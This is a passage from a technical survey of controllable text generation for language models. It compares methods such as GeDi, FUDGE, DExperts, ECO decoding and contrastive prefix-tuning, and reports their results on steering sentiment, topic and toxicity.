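The initial steering strength depends on whether t includes the prompt, which the paper does not specify. Its algorithm initializes t and both running products to 1 without mentioning a prompt. In topic control, the topic word counts as the first token. If prompt tokens also count, a 150-character prompt, or roughly 35 tokens, would lower the starting power from 15 to about 0.4, and the extreme early values would never occur.

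The filter does not fade in the same way, because taking a root leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. At the fortieth token it would still remove "awful" from the example. This may explain what Krause and colleagues found when they tested the two mechanisms separately and together on sentiment, with settings chosen to give similar perplexity. According to a classifier, the filter alone reached the target sentiment in 95 per cent of texts and the combination in 96 per cent. The weighting alone reached 86 per cent and needed ω = 600, a strength at which the power on the likelihood ratio is still about 3 at the hundredth token. On toxicity, weighting alone worked better than filtering alone.

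The researchers also replaced the helper with an ordinary classifier small enough to run on the text with each candidate next token added. It was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with 600 hidden units. Steering with it was slightly slower than with GeDi, reached the target sentiment in only 73 per cent of texts and gave a worse perplexity. The generative helper did better at about the same running time, but it was also a much larger network that had already learned a great deal of English, so the test does not isolate the benefit of classifying by Bayes' rule.

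### The 2020 preprint and the 2021 paper

The name GeDi covers two versions of the method, which differ in how the helper learns. In the 2020 preprint, Krause and colleagues trained it with a mixture of two losses:

L = λ × L_g + (1 − λ) × L_d

L_g is the generative loss, the ordinary language-modelling loss on a text placed after its correct label. L_d is a discriminative loss, −ln P(a|x), which is low when Bayes' rule gives the text's correct class a high probability.

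The example sentence has a loss of 2.4 under the correct label and 2.9 under the wrong one. Its generative loss falls only if the 2.4 falls, but its discriminative loss also falls if the 2.9 rises, because the sentence is then less likely under the wrong label. Raising the 2.9 to 3.9 would lift the probability of the correct class from 0.62 to 0.82 and cut the discriminative loss from 0.47 to 0.20, without changing the generative loss.

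The preprint's classifier also had a learned scale factor and a learned bias for each class, and its filter had an additional threshold. Krause and colleagues compared mixed training (λ = 0.6) with the generative loss alone (λ = 1.0) on openings of book chapters. They report in their article that mixed training makes the helper a much stronger classifier and a more effective guide.

In the version published in 2021, however, Krause and colleagues trained the helper with the generative loss alone. The results in the rest of this section come from that version. They show that the contrast between labels at generation time is enough for GeDi to steer strongly, without discriminative training.

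The published version also steers GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the helper. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable next tokens, so GeDi reweighted only those. To make up for the shorter list, the researchers raised ω from 30 to 90 in their toxicity experiments. PPLM needs the model's internal states and gradients, so it could not steer GPT-3 through this interface.

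### Sentiment on book prompts

The main comparison with PPLM tested whether a helper trained on film reviews could control the tone of fiction. Krause and colleagues took 50 openings of book chapters, each at least 150 characters long, and continued them with GPT-2 XL, steered by either GeDi or PPLM. They used both greedy decoding with a repetition penalty and top-p sampling with p = 0.9. Annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book, and the researchers averaged three annotations per text. They also used a separate classifier, trained on film reviews, to check whether each text had the target sentiment.

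| Target and decoding | System | Positivity | Fluency | Classifier agreement (%) | p-value, positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, greedy | GeDi | 3.73 | 4.43 | 96 | 0.99 |
| | PPLM | 3.70 | 4.37 | 76 | |
| Positive, top-p | GeDi | 3.82 | 4.35 | 100 | 0.01 |
| | PPLM | 3.47 | 4.00 | 66 | |
| Negative, greedy | GeDi | 2.15 | 4.06 | 96 | 0.005 |
| | PPLM | 2.57 | 4.21 | 78 | |
| Negative, top-p | GeDi | 2.04 | 3.88 | 98 | 0.0005 |
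| | PPLM | 2.56 | 4.03 | 62 | |

(For the last row, the paper's main text gives a p-value of 0.005, but both figures are significant.)

GeDi had the stronger effect on tone in three of the four settings, by between a third and half a point on the five-point scale. Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.16 for positivity with greedy decoding and 2.89 with top-p. In the remaining setting, positive text with greedy decoding, annotators found no difference between the systems, even though GeDi scored 20 points higher on the classifier.

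With top-p sampling, GeDi's positive texts were significantly more fluent than PPLM's, but the two methods did not differ significantly in the other settings. Steering towards negative sentiment with greedy decoding significantly reduced fluency, from 4.35 for unsteered GPT-2 XL to 4.06 with GeDi.

The researchers tried to run PPLM well. They tested five step sizes to retune it for the larger model, and followed advice from PPLM's creators on which reviews to use for training its classifier. But they apparently left out the step in which PPLM generates several texts and keeps the best, so the comparison is between GeDi and PPLM's gradients alone. That step had nearly doubled PPLM's sentiment accuracy in the 2019 ablation. The gap in speed was much larger, with GeDi running more than 30 times as fast.

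The experiment also tested the helper generating text on its own. Annotators thought that 61 per cent of its texts resembled film reviews, compared with less than 5 per cent of GeDi's. In one prompt, a character called Tracy welcomed Jennifer and Bella to her desk, and the helper continued with praise for Jennifer Aniston's acting. CTRL, using its codes for Amazon reviews, produced texts that resembled such reviews 27 per cent of the time. These results fit the claim that the contrast removes film-review vocabulary, but they do not test it separately, because GPT-2 XL writes GeDi's text and already had no particular tendency to write film reviews.

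### Topics missing from the training data

To steer topics, Krause and colleagues trained the small model on news articles labelled with "true" followed by their real topic, or "false" followed by a randomly chosen wrong topic. The model learned to tell whether a topic word fits a text. Because the topic is an ordinary word, a user can enter one that never appeared in this training, and the model can draw on what GPT-2 had already learned about the word.

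To measure this, the researchers trained four helpers on news articles covering four topics, leaving out a different topic each time. GPT-2 XL then continued short openings of news stories, and a classifier trained on all four topics labelled the results. The figures are the percentages of texts that the classifier assigned to the target topic.

| Topic | Unsteered GPT-2 XL | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic left out | Helper writing alone, topic left out |
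|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22 | 72 | 30 | 28 |
| Sports | 6 | 91 | 62 | 12 |
| Business | 4 | 55 | 36 | 10 |
| Science | 68 | 83 | 84 | 50 |

The clearest success was sports, where steering with the word "sports" alone raised the share of texts on the topic from 6 to 62 per cent. For business the share rose from 4 to 36 per cent, but most texts were still off topic. Science had the highest share, at 84 per cent, but GPT-2 XL already produced science texts 68 per cent of the time without steering.

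GeDi was weakest on "world", where it raised the figure by only eight points, to 30 per cent, almost the same as the helper achieved by writing alone. This is probably because newspapers use "world" as the name of their foreign affairs section, and the word's everyday meaning is a poor guide to what that section contains. Control by an unseen keyword probably works only as well as the keyword describes the topic.

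The method also does not make the text more accurate. When steered towards "history", GPT-2 XL wrote that newly unearthed documents showed that Richard II, who died in 1400, was a descendant of Henry VIII.

### FUDGE: a classifier of unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a classifier trained on incomplete texts instead of GeDi's generative helper. Yang and Klein cut each training text off after every token and gave each fragment the label of the complete text, so a formal letter of 100 tokens became 100 examples. The classifier learns to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text will have the attribute. At each generation step, it scores only the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, which limits the computation.

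In principle, GeDi estimates the same quantity as FUDGE's classifier, the probability that a text beginning with the tokens x has label a. A perfect class-conditional model would give p(x|a), the probability that a text with label a begins with x, and Bayes' rule would convert this into the first probability. GeDi departs from that probability when it takes the t-th root, applies a large exponent and filters the candidates. Yang and Klein remark that GeDi relies on several heuristics.

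They use no exponent themselves. They note that multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant would be easy, but the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. Their topic control still has something close to a strength setting. It adds up the log-probabilities that each word on a topic list will appear later in the text, and multiplies the sum by 4/N, where N is the number of words on the list. They justify the 4 as the number of listed words a text needs to be on topic, and they chose it by testing a separate list of fantasy words.

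Rhyming verse shows the benefit of predicting the finished text. Given the first line of a couplet by Shakespeare, each system had to write a second line of ten syllables that kept the metre, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. To rhyme with "fear", one FUDGE line ends "That's pretty clear". "Clear" would already have been plausible after seven syllables, but writing "pretty" first put the rhyme on the tenth. FUDGE met all the conditions in 44 per cent of couplets. PPLM never did, because its classifiers for metre and rhyme, which use GPT-2's internal vectors, were very poor.

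Annotators compared texts from FUDGE and PPLM in pairs, using the seven topics from the original PPLM experiments. They judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, against 45 per cent of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency. Both systems steered GPT-2 medium, and PPLM ran without its selection step. PPLM needs no training to steer with a word list, whereas Yang and Klein trained FUDGE's classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2.

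Researchers have since applied FUDGE to newer models. In *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026) steer a large language model with two small classifiers, one that favours engaging headlines and one that penalises clickbait. Their system has an adjustable weight for each classifier, the kind of strength setting that Yang and Klein avoided on principle.

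### DExperts: two models and a constant power

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, keep GeDi's contrast but do not calculate a class probability. They fine-tune one small language model on text with the wanted attribute, the expert, and another on text with the opposite attribute, the anti-expert. The new probability of a candidate v is

new probability of v ∝ p(v) × ( p⁺(v) / p⁻(v) )^α

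where p is the base model, p⁺ the expert and p⁻ the anti-expert. Before combining them, DExperts restricts the candidates to those that top-k or top-p sampling would allow from the base model alone, so the experts cannot bring back a token that the base model considers very unlikely.

The fraction in this formula is the likelihood ratio that GeDi also uses, but the two methods raise it to different powers. DExperts uses the same power for every token, 3.2 in the sentiment experiments, whereas GeDi's power is roughly ω(1 − P)/t. With ω = 30 and a neutral text, GeDi's power falls below 3.2 at the fifth token, if the count starts after the prompt. Apart from the effect of its filter, GeDi would then steer more strongly than DExperts for the first four tokens and more weakly after that.

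In their sentiment test, Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 large write continuations of up to 20 tokens to prompts. They called a prompt "neutral" if the unsteered model continued it positively and negatively about equally often, and "negative" if the model continued it only negatively. The table shows how often a classifier judged the continuations positive when the target was positive.

| Method | Neutral prompts (%) | Negative prompts (%) | Perplexity |
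|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 large | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 |
| DExperts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that combining the models' probabilities directly steers better than using them to estimate a class. The evidence is suggestive, but the systems also differed in other ways. The experts learned from the same collection of film reviews as the classifier that judged the texts, while GeDi's helper learned from a different one. This is a less likely explanation for DExperts' lead, because GeDi did slightly worse when Liu and colleagues retrained it on the experts' data. The experts in the table were also larger than GeDi's helper, but size does not explain the lead either, because DExperts still beat GeDi with experts based on GPT-2 small, scoring 94.6 per cent on neutral prompts and 31.6 per cent on negative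 ones. Human judges also preferred DExperts for turning negative prompts positive. For turning positive prompts negative, they found GeDi almost as effective, though much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

Another experiment suggests that both sides of the contrast matter. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the base model, the share of positive texts fell to 60.7 per cent on neutral prompts and 4.4 per cent on negative ones. Part of the fall may come from using a lower power, 2.0 instead of 3.2. But this version also compares a general model with one trained on negative film reviews, so the ratio makes words about films less likely, as well as negative words. With an expert trained on positive film reviews, the effect on film words cancels out.

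### ECO decoding: adjusting the strength at each step

A constant power has a drawback because some positions in a sentence leave room for a choice of words and others do not. Many words could follow "as soon as", but the word after "as soon" is almost certainly "as", and steering there can only do harm. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) adjusts the strength according to entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as more tokens become plausible.

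At each step, ECO decoding calculates the entropy e of the base model's distribution over its top candidates, and likewise for the attribute classifier's scores. Each entropy gives an exponent:

exponent = 1 + 1 / (1 + e)

The new probability is then proportional to the base model's probability raised to its exponent, multiplied by the attribute score raised to λ times its own exponent, where λ is a fixed strength. The base model's exponent falls from 2 when the model is certain of the next word toward 1 when it is very uncertain, which gives the attribute score more influence. Since both exponents lie between 1 and 2, their ratio can only vary between 1/2 and 2, so the user still has to choose a sensible λ.

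Shin and colleagues tested ECO decoding on dialogue, where the system had to reply with a given emotion. On DialoGPT, a conversational model based on GPT-2 with 176 million parameters, it raised FUDGE's accuracy from 77.0 to 81.0 per cent with almost no change in grammar. It also improved Director by 2.9 points and DASC by 1.1, two methods that build the attribute classifier into the language model. The gain shrank on larger models. With Director, it was 0.4 points on a 1.1-billion-parameter DialoGPT model and 0.2 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

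The ECO decoding paper did not test its method on GeDi or DExperts. The reason given is that they need a separate language model for every value of an attribute. This is true of DExperts, but GeDi uses one small model for both labels. Like ECO decoding, GeDi varies its weighting from step to step, but the weighting weakens as the text gets longer, whether or not several next words are plausible.

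## Contrastive prefixes: training vectors that stand before the text

GeDi compares two labels at every token, so its helper model has to run throughout generation. Qian and colleagues moved a similar comparison into training, which produces a short block of vectors for each attribute. To steer the base model, a user puts one block in the key-value cache ahead of the prompt and generates text as usual.

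### Prefix-tuning

The vectors come from prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang developed for tasks such as turning a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. Prefix-tuning trains the keys and values at the start of the cache, at every layer, instead of computing them from words. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, and its keys and values are vectors of 1,024 numbers, so each position in the prefix has 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 trainable numbers.

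During training, the frozen model processes an example with the current prefix in its cache. The loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the example's target text. A backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the prefix, and the update changes only the prefix. Unlike PPLM's changes to the cache, these updates accumulate over the whole training set.

Training the prefix at every layer improves results. When Li and Liang trained only ten input embeddings and let GPT-2 compute the higher layers from them, the BLEU score on the restaurant task fell from 69.7 to 62.2. BLEU measures overlap with sentences written by people. Longer prefixes helped up to about ten positions for tables and 200 for news summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling but test scores fell slightly, a sign of overfitting.

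Li and Liang found that updating the prefix directly was unstable and sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they reparametrised it. They trained a smaller matrix, with 512 numbers per position for the table tasks, and a feedforward network that expands each row to full size. After training, they kept only the expanded vectors. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) suggest that this helps because it gives the keys and values a shared structure, which lets training find a good prefix from fewer examples. Qian and colleagues use a simpler version, replacing the network with a single matrix for each prefix.

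### Training prefixes against each other

Sentiment is what Qian and colleagues call an aspect, and its possible values, positive and negative, are attributes. Plain prefix-tuning would train one prefix on positive reviews and another on negative ones, independently. Qian and colleagues instead train all the prefixes of an aspect together, with the loss

L = 0.8 × L_LM + 0.2 × L_d

L_LM = −ln p(x|y)

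L_d = −ln( p(x|y) / Σ p(x|y′) )

Here y is the correct label of the training text x, and p(x|y) is the probability that the frozen GPT-2 assigns to the text when prefix y precedes it. The sum runs over every prefix in the aspect, including the correct one. L_LM is the loss from prefix-tuning. L_d is a discriminative loss, which is low when the text is much more likely under its own prefix than under the others.

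Suppose the training text is "a superb film", with a positive label, and the two prefixes give these invented probabilities:

| Token | Positive prefix | Negative prefix |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| superb | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Whole text (product) | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

The correct label has a probability of 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00025) = 0.8. The next table shows how three changes to the prefixes would affect the loss.

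| Change | L_LM | Probability of correct label | L_d | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.91 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 5.57 |
| "superb" rises to 0.08 under the positive prefix | 6.21 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 5.00 |
| "superb" falls to 0.0025 under the negative prefix | 6.91 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 5.54 |
| "film" rises to 0.50 under both prefixes | 6.21 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 5.02 |

Both losses fall when "superb" becomes more likely under the positive prefix. Only the discriminative loss also falls when the word becomes less likely under the negative prefix, because plain prefix-tuning never trains the negative prefix on positive texts. Making "film" equally more likely under both prefixes leaves the discriminative loss unchanged but lowers the language-modelling loss a good deal, so both prefixes still learn to write about films.

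This discriminative loss has the same form as the one in GeDi's 2020 preprint. Krause and colleagues used it to train all the weights of a separate GPT-2 medium, whereas Qian and colleagues used it to train only the prefixes, keeping the base model frozen. The preprint's loss contrasts two labels, while the prefix version can contrast many.

The preprint also divides each text's log-probability by its length and multiplies it by a learned scale, and the prefix loss does neither. For example, a text of 50 tokens might be on average 0.2 more likely per token, in log-probability, under its own prefix than under one other prefix. Without the division, the correct label's probability is 0.99995 and the loss is almost zero. With the division and a scale of 1, the probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. As written, the prefix loss therefore has little further effect on training once a small average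 difference per token separates the labels, and most of its effect comes from texts whose labels the prefixes don't yet separate clearly.

After training, GPT-2 runs with only the prefix for the desired attribute. The contrast requires extra computation only during training, when each text has to be scored under every prefix in the aspect, or 14 times for a set of 14 topics. The result differs somewhat from GeDi's because GeDi compares the labels during generation, so words that are equally likely under both don't affect the steering. A contrastive prefix conditions the model directly, so whatever a sentiment prefix has learned about films also influences the text.

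### How much the contrast adds

To measure the effect of the discriminative loss, Qian and colleagues trained prefixes with and without it. They used GPT-2 medium with prefixes of ten positions, and generated texts of at most 50 tokens from the short prompts in the PPLM experiments. They trained the sentiment prefixes on 11,250 film reviews, and the topic prefixes on AGNews (four news topics) and on DBPedia (14 categories). They also repeated the contrastive training with only 24 or 1,000 examples per attribute. Each cell below gives the percentage of texts that a classifier assigned to the target, with perplexity in brackets.

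| Target | Unsteered | Plain prefixes, all data | Contrastive, 24 examples | Contrastive, 1,000 examples | Contrastive, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 43.8 (13.6) | 65.1 (14.1) | 66.9 (21.1) | 74.1 (14.6) | 79.9 (14.3) |
| Positive | 56.2 (13.6) | 75.5 (13.7) | 81.3 (19.4) | 79.3 (15.5) | 83.3 (14.0) |
| AGNews topics | 25.0 (14.1) | 85.5 (24.3) | 81.5 (56.3) | 89.5 (24.3) | 91.6 (22.7) |
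| DBPedia topics | 7.2 (14.1) | 56.5 (25.2) | 80.6 (45.0) | 89.3 (36.2) | 90.3 (35.4) |

The contrast helped in all four rows, by far the most on DBPedia, where control rose by 34 points. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the number of topics, because with 14 of them each prefix has to capture what is unique to its own topic. More data would probably not have brought the plain prefixes level, since contrastive prefixes trained on 24 examples per topic (336 texts in all) beat plain prefixes trained on half of DBPedia by 24 points. The contrast made a similar difference in avoiding toxic text.

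The gain on DBPedia came with a rise in perplexity from 25 to 35, though for sentiment and AGNews perplexity either fell or hardly changed. The very small training sets also reduced fluency. On AGNews, perplexity was 56 with 24 examples per topic, against 23 with all the data. With a thousand examples, control was within about six points of the full-data result on every target. Measured by the same sentiment classifier, contrastive prefixes beat PPLM by 13 points on average, almost entirely because of negative sentiment, and scored below GeDi, whose text had a much higher perplexity.

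Qian and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 throughout, so their results do not show how much the gain varies between training runs. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found a smaller gain in an independent rerun, reported in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*. They also used GPT-2 medium, film reviews and AGNews, but different prompts and a different sentiment classifier. The contrast raised average sentiment control from 71.9 to 78.7 per cent, a gain of 7 points compared with 11 in the original experiment, and topic control from 84.8 to 85.8 per cent. They did not repeat the DBPedia test, so the most impressive result comes from a single run.

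### Learning prefixes from unlabelled text

Qian and colleagues also devised a version for unlabeled text. It assumes only that the aspect has a known number of attributes, here two. It processes each training text as follows.

1. An encoder, made of another GPT-2 and a linear layer, turns the text into a vector of the same size as a prefix.
2. The system measures the distance from this vector to each prefix and gives the nearer prefix a higher probability.
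3. A Gumbel-Softmax step picks a prefix. It adds random noise to the scores and applies a softmax with a temperature, which yields something close to a choice of one prefix but still has a gradient. The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.5 during training, so the choices become sharper.
4. The frozen GPT-2 predicts the text with the chosen prefix in front. Random masking hides half of the input tokens, so the prediction has to depend more on the prefix.
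5. A KL penalty keeps the probabilities of the two prefixes close to equal, which discourages the encoder from assigning every text to the same one.
6. A margin loss pushes the two prefixes apart.

The margin loss stands in for L_d, which needs a label. If z is the chosen prefix and z̄ the opposite one, it is

L_c = max( m − |p(z|x) − p(z̄|x)|, 0 )²

where m is a fixed margin and Bayes' rule supplies the two probabilities, as before. With an invented margin of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.09, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give zero. When training is finished, a person has to look at the output to find out which prefix is which.

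The method reached 77.6 per cent for positive sentiment but 40.7 per cent for negative sentiment, below the 43.8 per cent of GPT-2 with no prefix. Qian and colleagues suggest that the difference between positive and negative reviews is too subtle for the encoder. Because the procedure doesn't specify sentiment as the basis for sorting, the encoder may have sorted the texts by something else.

Their ablation of the margin loss supports this reading. The classifier had only two labels, so a negative score of 40.7 per cent means that 59.3 per cent of the texts written with the "negative" prefix were positive, 18 points fewer than with the positive prefix. Without the margin loss, the shares of positive texts were 45.1 and 64.1 per cent, a gap of 19 points. The margin loss shifted both prefixes towards positive text without widening the difference between them. The gap for supervised contrastive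 prefixes was 63 points. The unsupervised method did much better on toxicity, where the two kinds of text differ more obviously.

### Controlling two aspects at once

Training a prefix for "positive text about a company" in the usual way requires texts labelled for both sentiment and topic, and such datasets are rare. Qian and colleagues tried two methods that don't need them, using Amazon reviews for sentiment and DBPedia for topic.

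The simple way to combine two aspects is to train their prefixes separately and concatenate them in the cache, which makes a prefix of 20 positions. Their order made no difference to the results. The other way is joint training, in which every text has a label for one aspect and the encoder from the unsupervised method predicts the other. Joint training starts from the prefixes trained for single aspects. The encoder trains alone for 80,000 steps, then the encoder and prefixes train together for another 80,000, using the discriminative loss and a loss on the encoder's predictions for the labelled aspect.

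| Sentiment target | Method | Sentiment control (%) | Topic control (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Unsteered | 58.5 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| | Concatenation | 66.0 | 64.9 | 18.2 |
| | Joint training | 81.2 | 76.9 | 41.3 |
| | Joint, no discriminative loss | 61.0 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| Positive | Unsteered | 41.5 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| | Concatenation | 81.8 | 71.2 | 16.8 |
| | Joint training | 88.9 | 73.1 | 38.5 |
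| | Joint, no discriminative loss | 81.0 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

Joint training improved control, mainly for negative text, but more than doubled the perplexity. Qian and colleagues say this does not sacrifice too much linguistic quality, which is a generous description. For positive text, joint training raised sentiment control by only seven points and topic control by two.

The two aspects are scored separately, so the share of texts that met both targets is lower and could be much lower. For negative text under concatenation, it must lie between 31 and 65 per cent. Adding a second prefix also weakened the first. On the same prompts, the DBPedia prefixes reached 90.3 per cent alone and 65 to 71 per cent with a sentiment prefix.

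### What a prefix can change inside the model

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to a single attention head, the part of a layer that mixes information from earlier tokens. Let o be the head's output without a prefix, s the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and b the weighted average of the prefix's values. The new output is

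(1 − s) × o + s × b

At that layer, the prefix therefore only scales down the original output and adds a bias. It cannot change how the remaining attention is divided among the words of the text, whereas fine-tuning the weights can. Suppose a token gives 60 per cent of its attention to "film" and 20 per cent to each of two other words. If the prefix takes half of the total, the shares become 30, 10 and 10 per cent, and "film" still gets three times as much as either of the others.

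Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order 85 per cent of the time, but it never did so with a prefix. Another small model was trained on four tasks in equal proportion, with no indication of which one to perform. A prefix of one vector could select any of the four with at least 90 per cent accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93 per cent accuracy. However, a prefix failed on a task that required counting repeated digits. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, solved that task in 92 per cent of cases with the same number of trainable parameters.

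On this account, a prefix elicits what the model can already do. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a compatible view in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training data, and a prompt or prefix as evidence that conditions it. Their analysis implies that for some target tasks no prompt is enough and the weights must change.

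Prefixes suit attributes that the base model can already produce, such as sentiment and topic. GPT-2 already writes both positive and negative text, so a prefix only has to make one of them more likely. A prefix would work poorly for an attribute that the base model had never learned to produce.

It is less clear whether the same limits explain how prefixes behave in large models, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. They also show that a prefix at one layer can change the attention pattern in the next, though less freely than fine-tuning can. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these indirect changes are large in deep models, but that prefix-tuning still performs badly. They attribute this to competition for attention instead. Attention shares must sum to one, so the prefix and the text each get less attention when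 the other is long.

Their redesign removes the prefix from this competition by leaving attention over the text unchanged and adding a separate term, computed from the current token's query vector and a trained matrix. They tested it on three classification tasks with one training example per class, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Average accuracy over the six combinations of model and task was 70 per cent, against 62 per cent for LoRA and 41 per cent for ordinary prefix-tuning. Learning category names is a different task from giving text a tone, so the low score for ordinary prefixes is weak evidence about sentiment control on these models. But the competition follows from how attention works and affects steering too. It may be why two concatenated prefixes each had less effect than one alone.

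Control strength depends on s. Users can increase control through PPLM's step size or GeDi's exponent, but the contrastive prefixes of 2022 have no such setting during generation. Training fixes the vectors, and s then depends on the text around them. Each prefix therefore has a single operating point for a given way of sampling, and its effect can drift as the text grows.

### Fading control in longer texts

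Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, call this drift attention dilution. If every position attracted the same attention on average, the prefix's share would be its length divided by the total length. With ten prefix vectors and a five-token prompt, the prefix would receive 15 per cent of the attention after 50 generated tokens and 2 per cent after 500. Real attention is uneven, but the shares Yang and colleagues measured fell along a curve of this shape.

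On GPT-2 medium, plain prefixes, contrastive prefixes and a third method, Air-Decoding, all controlled the text less accurately as it got longer. Air-Decoding uses models conditioned by prefixes in a Bayes calculation like GeDi's. In its 512-token texts, the first half had the target sentiment in 92 per cent of cases and the second half in 75 per cent. At 256 tokens, the two halves differed by less than three percentage points. Qian and colleagues tested texts of only up to 50 tokens, too short for much of this decline to appear. GeDi has a similar weakness for an unrelated reason, since its formula divides by the length of the text.

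The remedy in *LaPA²* needs no training. It adds α × ln(l / l_pre) to the score of each prefix position before the softmax that sets the attention shares. Here l is the total length, l_pre is the prefix length and α sets the strength. This multiplies the prefix's weight by (l / l_pre)^α. With α = 0.5 and equal attention otherwise, the prefix's share in the example would fall from 32 to 12 per cent between the 50th and the 500th token, compared with 15 to 2 per cent without the correction. With α = 1 it would settle at one half. Yang and colleagues report better control in long texts for six prefix-based methods, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. The correction also lets users adjust the strength of control, which contrastive prefixes did not allow.

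### Later changes to the training signal

The film vocabulary in the worked example is also a problem in practice. Ma and colleagues measured it with a news-topic classifier that assigns up to 98 per cent of the film reviews used in training to science and technology. They defined each system's bias as the distance from 50 per cent of the share of its sentiment texts assigned to that topic. The bias was 27.5 points for unsteered GPT-2, 40.6 for plain prefixes and 39.9 for contrastive prefixes. Contrastive training removed almost none of the drift, as expected, because its loss does not change when "film" becomes more likely under both prefixes.

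Their method, Focused Prefix Tuning, trains a specific prefix on the texts with the wanted attribute and a general prefix on all the texts, whatever their labels. At each step of generation, GPT-2 runs once with each, and the next-token probabilities become

new probability of v ∝ p_s(v) × ( p_s(v) / p_g(v) )^(α − 1)

where p_s comes from the specific prefix and p_g from the general one. This is close to the formula of DExperts, with prefixes in place of separately tuned models. The ratio boosts "superb" but not "film", which is about equally likely under both prefixes.

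But the specific prefix still raises the probability of "film", so the formula removes only part of the drift. Consistent with this, the bias fell to 34.8 points but stayed above that of unsteered GPT-2. Sentiment control rose from 71.9 per cent with plain prefixes to 80.3 per cent. It reached 89.0 per cent with contrastively trained specific prefixes, which suggests that contrast in training and contrast during generation have partly different effects. When Ma and colleagues replaced the general prefix with unsteered GPT-2, control fell to 67.9 per cent, presumably because the ratio then favoured film vocabulary as well. The method's drawback is that it again requires a contrast at every token, which Qian and colleagues had eliminated.

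*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) keeps the contrast in training but changes what the vectors learn to predict. It trains about ten vectors, at the input layer only. At each position in a training text, the candidates are the 70 most probable next tokens under the frozen GPT-2 large (110 for negative sentiment). A sentiment classifier scores the text so far with each candidate added. One loss rewards high-scoring candidates, and an "unlikelihood" loss, −ln(1 − p) weighted towards low-scoring candidates, penalises those. Neither loss uses the word that actually comes next in the film review. The vectors thus learn to choose among words that are already plausible under GPT-2, which is the sort of task a prefix can do, according to the theory.

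Zhang and Song compared this with ordinary training of the same kind of vectors. They took prompts from general web text and counted the generated texts that contained any of ten words common in film reviews, such as "movie", "director" and "audience".

| Target | Training | Control, neutral prompts (%) | Control, opposed prompts (%) | Texts with film words (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
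| Positive | Ordinary | 78.1 | 40.9 | 69.6 | 38.2 |
| | DisCup, no unlikelihood loss | 91.6 | 49.9 | 3.9 | 44.2 |
| | DisCup | 95.0 | 65.0 | 3.2 | 48.7 |
| Negative | Ordinary | 73.2 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 39.6 |
| | DisCup, no unlikelihood loss | 90.6 | 60.8 | 3.5 | 36.7 |
| | DisCup | 93.6 | 68.8 | 3.0 | 45.6 |

Changing the prediction targets alone removed nearly all the film vocabulary. The unlikelihood loss mattered mainly for opposed prompts, which GPT-2 would normally continue with the opposite sentiment. It also raised perplexity somewhat.

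The control figures probably overstate how well DisCup works. The classifier used to train its vectors and the one used to judge its output both learned from the Stanford collection of film reviews, so DisCup was trained almost directly for the test. Ratings from five people gave some support: DisCup's texts scored 7.8 out of 10 for matching the target sentiment, against 5.3 after ordinary training, but the raters saw only 20 texts from each system. The count of film words is a firmer result because it does not depend on a classifier. Zhang and Song did not test contrastive prefixes, so their figures cannot show which of the two training signals gives stronger control.

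## What each method costs to train, store and run

PPLM needs little or no training but is slow to generate each token. GeDi and contrastive prefixes take hours to train but then generate text much faster. The timings below come from GPT-2 models on GPUs of the time, so they are useful for comparing the methods but do not predict running times on current models.

### Labelled data and training

A PPLM word list needs no labelled data or training. A PPLM classifier must be trained on labelled texts, such as film reviews for sentiment or the public collection of toxic comments that Dathathri and colleagues used for toxicity. This training takes little compute. GPT-2 converts each text into a vector that never changes, because the model's weights are frozen, so software can compute the vectors once and fit the classifier's single layer to them without a backward pass through GPT-2.

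Training GeDi's helper takes much more computation because fine-tuning updates all 345 million of its weights. Krause and colleagues report that the training took less than a day on one GPU. They trained the sentiment helper on 11,250 film reviews, and Qian and colleagues used the same number for their sentiment prefixes. Prefixes can also be trained on a few dozen examples, but the resulting text is somewhat less fluent.

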